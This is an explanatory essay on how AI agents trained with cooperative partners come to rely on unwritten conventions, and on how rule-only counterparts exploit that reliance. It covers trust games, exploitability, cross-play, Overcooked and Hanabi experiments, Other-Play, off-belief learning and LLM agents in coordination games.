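# AI agents that expect unwritten conventions to be kept, and how they are exploited

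## Written rules, unwritten conventions and how a counterpart can exploit the difference

Many AI systems now play games with other agents, share roads with them, and bargain or trade with them on somebody's behalf. Such a system learns from how its partners behave. If they always mean the usual thing by a hint, or always pay what they owe, the system can come to depend on that behaviour even though nothing compels it. This dependence does no harm until the system meets somebody who follows only the written rules.

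The *formal rules* of an interaction are what the game, protocol or environment permits and enforces. Chess software, for example, rejects a diagonal move by a rook. A *convention* is a regularity that players keep because they expect each other to keep it, though no formal rule requires it. A *rule-only counterpart* is a player who does whatever the formal rules permit and keeps a convention only when doing so is to their advantage. This can be a person, a program that has learned a single game, or an *LLM agent*, which is a large language model set up to act over many steps, such as in negotiating or trading.

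A program that ships goods before payment "expects" buyers to pay in the sense that shipping first works well if they pay and badly if they don't. The program need not believe anything about buyers.

### Conventions that hold themselves up, and conventions that don't

Most later work on convention starts from a 1969 book by the philosopher David Lewis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) explains that Lewis begins with coordination problems, in which people have several ways of fitting their actions together to mutual benefit. For example, two friends want to eat together at either Luigi's or Fabio's. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they pick the same restaurant and 0 if they don't, and neither cares which restaurant it is.

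For Lewis, a convention is an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. Everyone conforms and expects the others to conform. People have roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes, and each wants general conformity as long as nearly everyone else conforms. A different regularity would have worked as well. All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that each person knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Driving on the right in the United States is the stock example.

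A driver who switches to the left while everyone else keeps right will crash. Conventions like this need little policing, and a counterpart that follows only written rules gains nothing by breaking them, because the breach hurts whoever commits it. The economist Robert Sugden described cases where a breach can benefit whoever commits it. In one, two academics swap houses every summer. Leaving the other's house in a mess is easier than looking after it, but both do better if both take care. Over many summers, Sugden argues, they may settle into tit-for-tat, where each takes care as long as the other does and answers a breach by being careless for a fixed period before taking care again.

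Lewis's definition excludes this pattern, yet people plainly rely on one another to keep such arrangements, even though anyone who slacks in a single summer comes out ahead. A small change, mostly deleting Lewis's clause about preferring general conformity, would include them. The broader definition fits promises, payments and fair prices, and it covers the conventions that can be exploited.

### A sale with no duty to pay

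A seller, for example, can ship goods to a buyer and wait for the money, or demand cash on delivery. No rule obliges the buyer to pay for goods that have already arrived. Shipping first earns the seller 3 if the buyer pays and loses it 5 if the buyer does not, while cash on delivery earns 1 either way.

| Seller's choice | Buyer who pays without being forced | Rule-only buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Ship first | 3 | −5 |
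| Cash on delivery | 1 | 1 |

In this example, the goods cost the seller 5 and sell for 8, and a courier charges 2 to collect the money at the door. A seller trained only with buyers who pay learns to ship before being paid, because training favours whatever earned most with those buyers, and shipping first earns 3 rather than 1. It then loses 5 to the first buyer who follows only the written rules and doesn't pay.

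Economists call this structure a trust game. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation among language models, uses a version with an investor and a business owner. The investor has already put in $1 and decides whether to add another $4. The business multiplies the total investment by four, and the owner decides whether to share the proceeds equally. If the investor adds the $4, each of them gets $10 if the owner shares, but otherwise the owner gets $20 and the investor gets nothing.

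The owner earns more by keeping everything, whatever the investor does. An investor who realizes this holds back the $4, the owner keeps the rest, and each ends up with $4 instead of $10. The same reasoning applies to the seller. If it assumes that the buyer will do whatever the rules allow, it has no reason to ship first, so a seller that does ship first is relying on something outside the rules.

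Tewolde and colleagues class the trust game among the *social dilemmas*, games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. In their version of the best-known one, the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Two cooperators therefore do better than two defectors, but either would do better still by defecting alone. The sale is a lopsided social dilemma because only the buyer is tempted to cheat. The seller's option looks selfish but is a precaution.

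### Policies, partners and scores

A *policy* is an agent's complete way of choosing actions based on what it has observed. "Always ship first" is a policy, and so is "ship first until a buyer fails to pay, then demand cash". Researchers often produce policies by *self-play*, training in which an agent plays with or against copies of itself, as when a chess program plays both White and Black. *Cross-play* is a test that pairs agents from separate training runs. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that learn by self-play to swerve out of each other's way. Each run settles on left or right by chance, so robots from different runs crash half the time.

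Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, put this into a formula. Write J for the average score that two policies earn together, and let A and B be two pairs of policies from separate runs. The self-play score of pair A is J(A₁, A₂). The cross-play score swaps the partners and averages the two mixed teams:

XP(A, B) = ½ [ J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂) ]

If a safe pass counts as 1 and a crash as 0, the robots score 1 in self-play and ½ on average in cross-play. A large gap between these scores is a sign that the agents rely on arbitrary conventions from their own training.

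"Separate" runs usually share the same code and differ only in their random starting point. Wolski and colleagues checked whether this makes for a weak test, using eleven working variants of one training method in Yokai, a cooperative game environment. Partners from the same variant averaged 4.89 and partners from different variants averaged 4.85, so using runs of the same code seems sound, at least for that game and method.

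Cross-play matters most for *zero-shot coordination*, which means cooperating with a partner never met in training, with no chance to agree on anything first. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with two strangers who each choose one of ten identical levers and get 1 point if they choose the same one. If they guess, they get 0.1 points on average. If one lever is worth only 0.9 points, both should choose it, because it is the only one they can tell apart from the rest.

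A *best response* is the policy that gives a player the highest payoff against a given policy of the other player. If the other driver keeps right, the best response is to keep right too, but if a seller always ships before being paid, the buyer's best response is to take the goods and not pay. The driver and the buyer choose by the same rule, and one cooperates and the other cheats only because their payoffs differ.

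*Exploitability* is how much a best-responding opponent gains against a policy beyond what sound play would allow it. The paper *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (2019) computes it by starting from a pair of policies, letting one player switch to a best response, and counting what that player gains:

gain = (highest value the player can reach against the fixed policy) − (value the player had before)

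In the sale, a buyer who switches from paying to not paying keeps the price of 8, so the exploitability of "always ship first" is 8. The exploitability of cash on delivery is 0, assuming that the buyer wants the goods at that price. A seller who ships first and isn't paid ends up 6 worse off than with cash on delivery, which would have earned it 1. This loss is 2 less than the exploitability because the seller saved the courier's fee of 2.

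In chess or Go the two numbers coincide, because one side's gain is the other side's loss. Such games also have a clear standard of sound play. At a Nash equilibrium each player's policy is a best response to the other's, and in a two-player game of pure opposition an equilibrium policy guarantees at least a certain result whatever the opponent does. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) contrasts this with games of common or mixed interest, which often have many incompatible solutions. A player who correctly follows one solution can still do badly with a partner who follows another.

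Exact exploitability is infeasible to compute for large games, because finding a true best response requires searching the whole tree of possible play. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) instead used search and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) to train an opponent against one fixed policy. The opponent learned to exploit an agent built on AlphaZero, the self-play design that DeepMind had used to master chess and Go. A test like this gives only a lower bound on a policy's exploitability, because a better opponent might exploit it more.

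### What an agent may wrongly expect

The seller's mistake concerns payment, but an agent can rely on its counterparts for other things too, and what a breach looks like depends on what the agent relies on them for.

One is a *shared code*, the expectation that a signal has its usual meaning. In Lewis's example, the sexton signals to Paul Revere with lanterns in the belfry: none means go home, one means warn that soldiers are coming by land, and two means warn that they are coming by sea. Two lanterns have no natural connection to the sea. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) describes such conventions as regularities that give an action a meaning beyond its direct effect. The paper studies Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. The rules guarantee the literal content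 of a hint, for instance that a certain card is red, but any further meaning, such as "play that card now", comes from the players.

An agent may also count on *restraint*, expecting the other side not to make a move that the rules permit. Sugden's conventions of property work this way. Two people want an item worth 2, and a fight would destroy half its value. They avoid the damage if whoever already holds the item is prepared to fight for it and the other gives way, though nothing stops the second person from fighting. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more everyday example, in which a new member of staff in a care home has to find out when people may change the television channel, even though the remote control works at any hour.

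*Good faith* is the expectation that statements are true and that people keep their promises. Lewis argued in a 1975 paper that a group uses a language when a convention of truthfulness and trust prevails in it. The objection is that self-interest does not sustain this convention as it sustains the rule of the road. Nearly everyone wants to avoid a crash, but many speakers want their listeners to believe something false, and the general expectation of truth gives them a reason to lie. This objection seems right, and it explains why good faith is so easy to exploit. It also separates good faith from a shared code, since a false promise works only if both sides understand it as a promise. In the sale, the buyer who orders goods and never pays has used the code correctly but broken a promise.

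### Three buyers who do not pay

Suppose the seller has shipped and no money arrives. The buyer may not know the convention and may have taken the parcel for a free sample. Or the buyer may come from a trade with a different convention, in which everyone settles accounts at the end of the quarter. Or the buyer may know what the seller expects, have noticed that no rule enforces it, and be profiting by not paying. Only the third buyer is exploiting the seller, but all three cases look the same to the seller on the day payment is due.

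Current systems are often ignorant of unwritten conventions. Li and colleagues placed language models as newcomers in small simulated communities, each with a hidden and deliberately arbitrary norm, such as an odd way of queueing. Anyone could break the norm, but whoever did received a red X that everybody could see. After 200 steps of watching and trying, the newcomer had to complete new tasks without violating the norm, and the best language model managed it in 55.3% of cases. The models sometimes corrected themselves after their own penalties but learned little from watching others. The penalty makes these norms closer to enforced rules than ordinary conventions are, so models that miss them will presumably also miss some expectations that carry no visible penalty.

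Agents that follow different conventions can do as much damage as agents with bad intent. In an experiment in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, researchers fine-tuned one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American driving practice, in which cars pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian practice of pulling over to the left. Together, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this fine-tuning. The models are old and the training examples were synthetic, but the mechanism depends on neither. Each model had learned a workable convention, and both had the same goal. The report calls this miscoordination and reserves "conflict" for failures among agents whose goals differ.

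Some partners of this sort can adapt. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) treats a convention as a set of mutually compatible policies, like the speakers of one language. Some partners, like bilinguals, belong to more than one set, and an agent can probe for a convention that both sides can follow. The buyer who settles quarterly, for example, might agree to pay on delivery if asked.

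Asking is much less useful with a rule-only counterpart, and such counterparts are easy to find. When Tewolde and colleagues put recent language models into single-round social dilemmas, every model defected throughout. An exploiter can also emerge without anyone intending to build one. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language models with ordinary reinforcement learning, each on its own reward, and the models became greedy in every game tried. These agents could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that the researchers ran at low thinking effort and found too cooperative. Such an agent may "know" the convention only in the sense that its policy gains when the other side keeps it.

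The three buyers differ in how they behave afterwards. A reminder may be enough for the one who misunderstood, and the quarterly payer will pay in time, whereas the rule-only buyer pays when a rule or the prospect of future business makes it worthwhile. *Conditional cooperation* means cooperating by default and stopping, at least for a time, when the other side does not. It gives the seller a chance to find out which kind of buyer it has, at the risk of losing 5. *Over-suspicion* means guarding against partners who would have cooperated, and so losing the gains from cooperation. A seller that treats every missed payment as a swindle, and demands cash from all its buyers from then on, gives up 2 on each later sale to someone who would have paid.

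## How training among cooperative partners builds in the assumption

A seller program can learn to ship goods before it is paid, even if nobody programmed it to trust buyers. The trust comes from reinforcement learning, which scores a policy by the reward it earns with the partners it happens to meet in training.

Write U(π, σ) for what policy π earns on average with partner σ. Training looks for the policy with the highest average over all its training partners:

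J(π) = E[ U(π, σ) ], with σ picked at random from the training partners

The E stands for that average. Sriraman and colleagues train their ConventionPlay agents with this objective, with every partner equally likely. Most of the methods below differ mainly in which partners they use. The average leaves out any kind of partner that is missing from training, so a policy can fail completely against that kind and still get a perfect score.

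### Precautions that earn nothing

Suppose one seller always ships first, while another ships first until a buyer fails to pay, and from then on demands cash from that buyer. If every buyer in training pays, the second seller never uses its precaution, and both earn 3 on every sale, so J does not favour the careful one. Which seller training produces depends on accidents, such as the random numbers the network started with.

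If the same buyers keep coming back, even a few rule-only buyers break this tie. Each later sale to a known non-payer earns 1 with cash on delivery and loses 5 without it, a difference of 6. But if only one buyer in a thousand is rule-only, the advantage of cash on delivery averages 0.006 per later sale, which training noise could easily hide.

Other precautions, such as demanding cash from everybody, cost something every time, so training among honest buyers removes them. Now let a share e of the buyers be rule-only, and suppose the seller can't tell them apart and never meets the same one twice. Shipping first then earns, on average,

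3(1 − e) − 5e = 3 − 8e

and cash on delivery still earns 1. The two are equal when e is 1/4. The seller learns to guard only if more than a quarter of its training buyers refuse to pay. With one in ten, it goes on shipping first, loses 5 to every tenth buyer and still averages 2.2, over twice what caution would bring.

This seller is doing the right thing by the standard of its training, but e describes the buyers in training, and the buyers it meets afterwards may be different. If half of them are rule-only, the seller loses 1 per sale on average. The policy itself may also raise that share, since a seller known to ship before being paid attracts buyers who don't intend to pay.

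### Opponents find weaknesses and teammates avoid them

In chess or Go, self-play supplies the hostile partner that the seller lacked. One copy's loss is the other's gain, so each copy is rewarded for finding the other's bad habits. A copy whose bad habit is found then loses until it changes that habit. Self-play doesn't find every weakness, as Timbers and colleagues showed by training an exploiter against an AlphaZero-style agent.

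In a cooperative game, both copies of the agent get the same reward, so a move that leads the partner into trouble also lowers the reward of the copy that made it. Each copy learns to avoid situations that the other handles badly. The weakness remains at the end of training because neither copy was rewarded for exposing it.

A wrong guess about the other player also does more harm in a cooperative game. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small decision trees. In the competitive tree, the program assumes that the human will play the best reply and picks the branch that would then give it 3. The human blunders, and the program gets 7. In the cooperative tree, the program picks a branch worth 8 if the human plays the best move. The human doesn't, and both get 1, the worst result in the tree.

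### Cooks who had only met themselves

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks in a small kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it in a dish. Each delivery earns them a joint reward. The researchers trained some agents by self-play, some in a population whose members practised with each other, and some partnered with a model that imitated recordings of human players.

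The first two kinds did very well with their own partners and far worse with a second imitation model, which the researchers had kept out of training and used as a stand-in for a person. With 60 real people, the differences were smaller. The agent trained on human play did better than the others in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. People learn to work around a partner that doesn't adapt, which probably helped the self-play agents.

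In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot, so an agent would wait for its human partner to take soup from that pot while the human was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents expected everyone to walk in the same direction, either clockwise or anticlockwise, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

These results may reflect unfamiliar situations rather than broken conventions. The imitation model plays erratically, so training with it may help by showing an agent more situations. Carroll and colleagues considered this explanation and thought it unlikely, but six years later Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found in *OvercookedV2* that unfamiliar situations explain most of the trouble between separately trained agents in the original game. They paired ten such agents with each other, saved every tenth situation that arose, and started later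 practice games from the saved situations. Each agent still practised only with itself, so the agents could not form a shared convention. In a kitchen where neither cook can finish a dish alone, the average cross-play score rose from 138 to 193, close to the self-play score of 200. In the largest kitchen, it rose from 59 to 140.

The same paper isolates the effect in a toy game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button controls two bulbs, one for each animal, so the bulb that lights up shows Bob which animal she saw, whichever button she presses, and the pair needs no convention. Yet the Bobs trained by self-play failed with other Alices, because each had only seen the bulbs that its own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random identified the animal correctly every time with every partner. The self-play Bobs' responses to unfamiliar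 bulbs had never affected their scores in training, just as the seller's response to non-payment never affected its score among honest buyers.

Gessler and colleagues also tried the older Overcooked agents, including the one trained on human play, in the simplest kitchen. When a person left plates on several counters, the agents sometimes stood in a corner or repeatedly picked up an onion and put it down, so someone could use a few plates to disable them deliberately.

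### A signal on the middle counter

The researchers then built kitchens where conventions matter. In OvercookedV2 the cooks see only the area around them, and a wrong delivery loses as many points as a correct one gains. In one set of kitchens, only one cook can see which dish is on order. That cook can take a small penalty to press a button that shows the other cook the recipe, or can try to communicate it another way without a penalty.

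Pairs trained by self-play chose the option that carried no penalty. For example, one cook would put an ingredient on the middle counter, and the other had learned what that meant. The recipe button is like cash on delivery in that it works with any partner, but each use carries a small penalty. An agent trained with a partner who already knows the code has no reason to accept that penalty.

The code failed with cooks from other training runs. Some pairs stalled completely, and others repeatedly delivered the wrong dish. The table gives average scores for the simpler kitchen with the button and for one without it, where the second cook has to work out the order from what the first puts in the pot.

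| Training method | Button kitchen, own partner | Button kitchen, stranger | Watching kitchen, own partner | Watching kitchen, stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154 | −55 | 172 | 36 |
| Self-play from varied situations | 156 | −17 | 170 | 112 |
| Other-Play | 122 | 4 | 149 | 47 |
| Fictitious co-play | 64 | 46 | 22 | 1 |

In the button kitchen, agents trained by self-play and paired with strangers scored below 0 on average, worse than two cooks who stood still, though results varied enormously from pair to pair. More varied situations helped a good deal when the signal was an ingredient in the pot, which has an obvious meaning, but much less when the signal's meaning was arbitrary. Other-Play, which discourages choices that rest on interchangeable labels, raised strangers' scores in the button kitchen to just above 0.

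### Training with a crowd

Fictitious co-play did best with strangers in the button kitchen and worst in the other. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method, which changes which partners the average J is taken over. The researchers trained 32 agents by self-play from different random starting points. They saved each one untrained, half-trained and fully trained, which gave 96 partners with different habits and levels of skill. Then they froze these partners and trained a new agent to do as well as possible with all of them, so the new agent had to do all the adapting. If a whole population learns together instead, each member does better by matching the rest, and they all end up playing much alike.

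The method worked well in the original Overcooked. With a model of human play as its partner, the agent's team made 10.6 deliveries per game on average, but only 4.7 when the researchers left untrained and half-trained partners out of its training. With a partner that moved at random, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0, so an agent seems able to cope with clumsy partners if it has trained with some. In a study with 114 people, teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered the most soup, and people preferred it to the other agents.

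An agent trained with a varied group of partners copes less well with people whose tastes none of those partners shared. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, where onion soup is the quicker way to score, so every fully trained partner makes onion soup. When a person who dislikes onions starts on tomato soup, the agent spoils it. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies the kitchens as well as the partners during training, and its method beat fictitious co-play and several others in Overcooked.

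Sriraman and colleagues add "bilingual" partners, who can switch among several conventions but not all. Their main agent trains with these and with partners who never change, and learns to try a better convention before adopting its partner's. In a simple matching game with a partner who only used the worst convention, it tried alternatives for three to six steps before conforming, while most other methods conformed within three. When some conventions were worth more than others, it scored 10 to 50% higher than other methods with adaptable partners and up to 5% lower with inflexible ones.

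The agent learns from this probing what a partner can do, but not whether the partner means well, because all its training partners do. Fictitious co-play and ConventionPlay give both players the same reward, so some training partners may be clumsy or stubborn, but none of them gains when the agent loses.

Cheating can even leave a shared reward unchanged. Suppose the goods in the sale are worth 10 to the buyer, and both sides are rewarded on their combined gain. If the seller ships first and the buyer pays, the seller gains 3 and the buyer gains 2, for a total of 5. If the buyer doesn't pay, the seller loses 5 and the buyer gains 10, so the total is still 5. Cash on delivery yields only 3 because of the courier's fee. A seller trained on this total would ship first even to a buyer who never pays, and training it with more varied buyers wouldn't change that. It would need its own reward and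 some partners who gain at its expense, although hostile partners can also teach an agent to distrust everybody.

### Language models that find the same thing natural

An LLM agent often gets no practice at its task. It reads a description of the task and acts, so its expectations of a partner come from its general training and the wording of the description. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested such agents in nine small cooperative games. "Text agents" had one role and chose each move during play, while "code agents" wrote a program in advance for both roles. The researchers told the agents in the instructions that they would play with independently produced partners.

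In one game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall between them. With the wall gone, Bob sees the animal and the pair is certain to finish with 5. Alice can also end the game at once for a score of 1, and Bob can decline to guess for a score of 0.5. The light can mean "cat" or "dog" equally well. Two strangers who each pick a meaning at random will match half the time and average 0, so removing the wall is the sensible choice.

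Many agents used the light. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the light could equally well mean a cat or a dog, then switched it on for a cat. Its stated reason was that an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, read the light as a warning and guessed "dog". Both models had described an arbitrary choice as the usual or natural one.

Hayler and colleagues measured how much the code agents' results depended on who wrote the other half of the program. They repeated the test with a short added instruction not to rely on any signal that could equally mean the opposite.

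| Who wrote the partner's half | Average score | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, in the same attempt | 9.75 | 5.50 |
| The same model, in another attempt | 2.41 | 4.55 |
| A different model | −0.51 | 4.46 |

Stronger models don't reliably do better. As text agents playing Alice, Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at low reasoning effort but removed it 74% of the time at high effort, while GPT-5.6 Sol removed it only 11% of the time even at high effort. The older GPT-5.2 removed it in about three-quarters of cases. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, that fell to about 5%, and coordination got worse. The model acted as though a copy would share its idea of the natural signal, but that idea wasn't consistent.

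The added instruction lowered earnings in a ten-round version of the game, where partners can agree on a code as they play and earn up to 100. Grok 4.1 Fast, as a text agent playing with itself, averaged 95.8 without the instruction and exactly 50 with it, because it gave up possible earnings for certainty in every round. This resembles over-suspicion, except that the agent is guarding against misunderstanding rather than bad faith.

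Code agents fell back on arbitrary conventions more often than text agents did, most commonly alphabetical order. Many programs put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off" (wrongly, since "off" comes first alphabetically), so they took a light that was on to mean cat. Many others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which reverses the meaning. A description in German would also reverse it, because *Hund* comes before *Katze*. In another game, one player shows a card as a hint about which of the partner's cards is the target. Text agents chose hints much as people do, by looking for a shared feature or ruling cards out, and scored about as well as people. Code agents sorted the cards alphabetically or by position and did badly.

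Hayler and colleagues describe this comparison as qualitative and don't isolate a cause. I think the most likely cause is hard to separate from the set-up, because a code agent writes both players at once and can build any code it invents for Alice into Bob as well.

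## Hanabi: measuring reliance on conventions and training without them

Hanabi is a card game in which two to five players work together to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's hand except their own. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in a teammate's hand. Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens, and each discard restores one. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit on any stack, the team loses one of its three lives. Under the usual scoring, a team that loses all three lives gets zero, and otherwise it gets a point for each card on the stacks, up to 25.

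Hanabi became a standard test of cooperation after *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reported that the learning programs of the time could not collaborate at all with unknown teammates. Good players get much of their information from what hints imply, so a program has to interpret hints as its partner intends them.

### One hint with two meanings

Suppose Alice tells Bob that one of his cards is green. The green stack is empty, so only a green 1 will fit, and Bob can't see any green cards. The deck has ten green cards: three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. If Bob takes the hint literally and plays the card, it has a seven in ten chance of failing.

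*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) describes a convention that changes this. If both players name a card's colour only when that card is playable, "green" also means "play it", and Bob can play the card without risk.

Now suppose Alice doesn't know the convention. She can see that Bob holds the only green 5, and she names its colour so that he won't throw it away. Her hint is true and within the rules, but Bob, following the convention, plays the card. The team loses a life and can no longer complete the green stack.

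Separately trained agents misunderstand each other in the same way, though their codes are stranger. In their earlier paper on Other-Play, Hu and colleagues describe an agent that named a certain colour to make its partner discard the first card, while an agent from another training run took the same hint to mean that it should play the second. Agents of this type averaged 23.97 points with the partners they had trained with and 2.52 with partners from other training runs.

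### Measuring the extra meaning

A low cross-play score shows that agents depend on conventions, but not where or how much. Hanabi allows a more direct measurement. The rules guarantee that hints are true, and every player can count the cards in view, so a computer can work out the exact chance that a given card will fail. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, compare this prediction with what happens:

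convention gap = average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate

In one of their examples, hints have narrowed a card down to red or blue and to a number from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3. Subtracting the cards in view leaves eight possibilities: the red 2, 3, 4 and 5, a blue 2, two blue 4s and a blue 5. Only the red 2 and the two blue 4s can be played successfully, so the predicted failure rate is 5/8.

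The gap is an average over many plays. Fukushima and Puphal give the example of five cards with predicted failure rates of 40%, 40%, 40%, 20% and 60%, which average 40%. If one of the five fails, the actual failure rate is 20% and the gap is +20 percentage points.

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap averages zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what the game has shown, and the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content. In a simulation that met these conditions, the gap averaged −0.01 points over two million plays. If the shuffle is fair and nobody has outside information, a gap other than zero means the partner's choices carried extra information.

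That information need not come from an agreed convention. A simple program that always played the newest card its partner had just pointed out reached +15.5 with a partner programmed to point out playable cards. A gap of zero is also ambiguous, because an agent that plays only cards it knows to be safe gets zero with any partner.

For pairs of people on a public Hanabi site, the predicted failure rate was 31.4% and the actual rate was 5.3%, a gap of +26.16 points. This gap is probably near the top of the range for people, since the site's community publishes and teaches its conventions. In one of them, the "finesse", a player gives a hint about one card to tell the partner to play a different card. Fukushima and Puphal found 193 cases in which someone played a card that no hint had pointed out, right after a colour hint about another card. Based on literal information, the predicted failure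 rate for these plays was 69.6%, and the actual rate was 5.7%.

People also took risks, judged by the literal information they had, with a program that gave them less reason to. Fukushima and colleagues analysed an older experiment in which 228 people played with three programs, assigned at random for each game. Two of the programs chose hints by reasoning about what the person should do next. The third, called Outer, gave informative hints without such reasoning. The predicted failure rates of the cards people played were similar with all three programs, between 38% and 41%. The actual rates were 14.4% and 17.6% with the two reasoning programs and 34.4% with Outer. People seem to have kept reading hints as advice even with Outer, which didn't choose its hints to advise them.

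### Other-Play: making arbitrary labels useless

Other-Play is designed to prevent agents from forming some of these codes. It uses the symmetries of a game, which are ways of relabelling it that change nothing important. Hanabi treats its five colours alike, so swapping the names of red and blue throughout leaves the game the same. The colours can be rearranged in 120 ways.

Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest joint score, J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play instead maximizes

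E[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ], with the relabelling φ picked at random

where φ(π₂) is the partner's policy with its labels rearranged. In practice, the training program gives each player a random set of colour names before every game, so that one player's red may be the other's blue. The program translates their hints and actions, and both learn from the score as usual.

If the agents start to use "red" to mean "play your first card", the code works only when both players happen to call the same colour red. That happens in one game in five, so training discourages the code. A hint that only identifies the red cards still works, because it points to the same cards whatever each player calls their colour.

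The method also picks the odd lever in the ten-lever game, because relabelling can swap any of the nine identical levers with one another but leaves the odd one unchanged.

In Hanabi, Other-Play raised the average score between separately trained agents from 2.52 to 15.32. When the agents also had to learn to predict which of their own cards were playable, it raised the score from 17.65 to 22.07. Scores with their own partners stayed close to 24. In a small test with 20 members of a board game club, people averaged 15.75 with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent, and lost all three lives in 45% of games rather than 85%. (These averages count the cards played before the team lost its last life.)

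Other-Play training doesn't remove conventions that treat all colours alike, because rearranging the colours leaves them unchanged. One Other-Play agent, for example, used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Hu and colleagues reported in 2021 that Other-Play agents consistently learned to use number hints as the signal to play. One of these agents scored an average of 22.81 with partners trained the same way, but only 4.05 with a partner that used colour hints as the signal to play.

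### Off-belief learning: treating past moves as random

Off-belief learning changes how an agent interprets what its partner has done. When Bob hears "green", the probability of each hand he might hold follows from Bayes' rule:

P(hand | hint) ∝ P(hand) × P(Alice gives this hint | hand)

Conventions affect the last factor. If Alice names green only for playable cards, that factor is zero for every green card except a 1, so Bob can be certain his card is a 1. If she had chosen her hint at random, the factor would be the same for every green card and would cancel out, leaving the literal three-in-ten chance of a 1.

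An agent at level 1 of off-belief learning always reasons in the second way, as if a random policy π₀ had made every past move. It does not expect future moves to be random, though. It assumes that from now on everyone will follow the policy it is learning, π₁, so the value of an action a is

Q(a) = E[ points from taking a now and then having everyone follow π₁ ], with the hidden cards drawn from the beliefs that π₀ implies

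The agent learns to take the action with the highest value.

For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues first generated games with random players and trained a network to guess a player's hidden hand from what that player had seen. Then, at each turn of training the level 1 agent, they drew an imagined hand from this network, applied the agent's chosen action to it and simulated the partner's reply. The agent learned from the imagined result while the real game continued separately. The reason behind a partner's hint didn't affect the imagined hand, so a private code couldn't help the agent.

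Level 1 is a useful teammate because it expects sensible moves in future. An agent trained to do its best with a random partner would have no reason to give hints, since the partner wouldn't act on them. Hu and colleagues show the difference in the cat-and-dog game, which Hayler and colleagues later used to test language models. The agent trained for a random partner ends the game at once, whereas level 1 removes the wall and earns 5 with every partner.

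Training can then be repeated with level 1 in the place of the random policy. Level 1 tends to share useful facts, so a level 2 agent takes a hint as a sign that the card is probably useful. Level 3 interprets hints as if level 2 had given them, and so on. In theory each level has only one possible result, so that separate training runs should produce the same policy, and in Hanabi they nearly do:

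| Agent | With its own partner | With an agent from another run | With a program imitating human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

### What literal play costs

Fukushima and colleagues measured the convention gap in new games between copies of these agents. They included a level 5 agent, which the 2021 paper does not report.

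| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Convention gap (percentage points) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.57 | 21.09 |
| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.40 | 23.45 |
| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.91 | 23.97 |
| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.88 | 24.05 |
| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.68 | 24.16 |
| Pairs of people | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.16 | 18.5 |

Reading every past move literally lowers the score by about 3 points out of 25, which is the gap between levels 1 and 5. Level 2 recovers more than three-quarters of that gap. Higher levels play cards that look riskier on literal information, yet they fail less often than level 1 does. People have the largest gap and the lowest average score, so the gap doesn't measure skill.

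Fukushima and Puphal found that three-quarters of level 5's gap comes from its habit of playing a card as soon as its partner has named the card's colour. Such plays made up 40.4% of the total. Based on literal information, 41.1% of them were expected to fail, but only 0.8% did.

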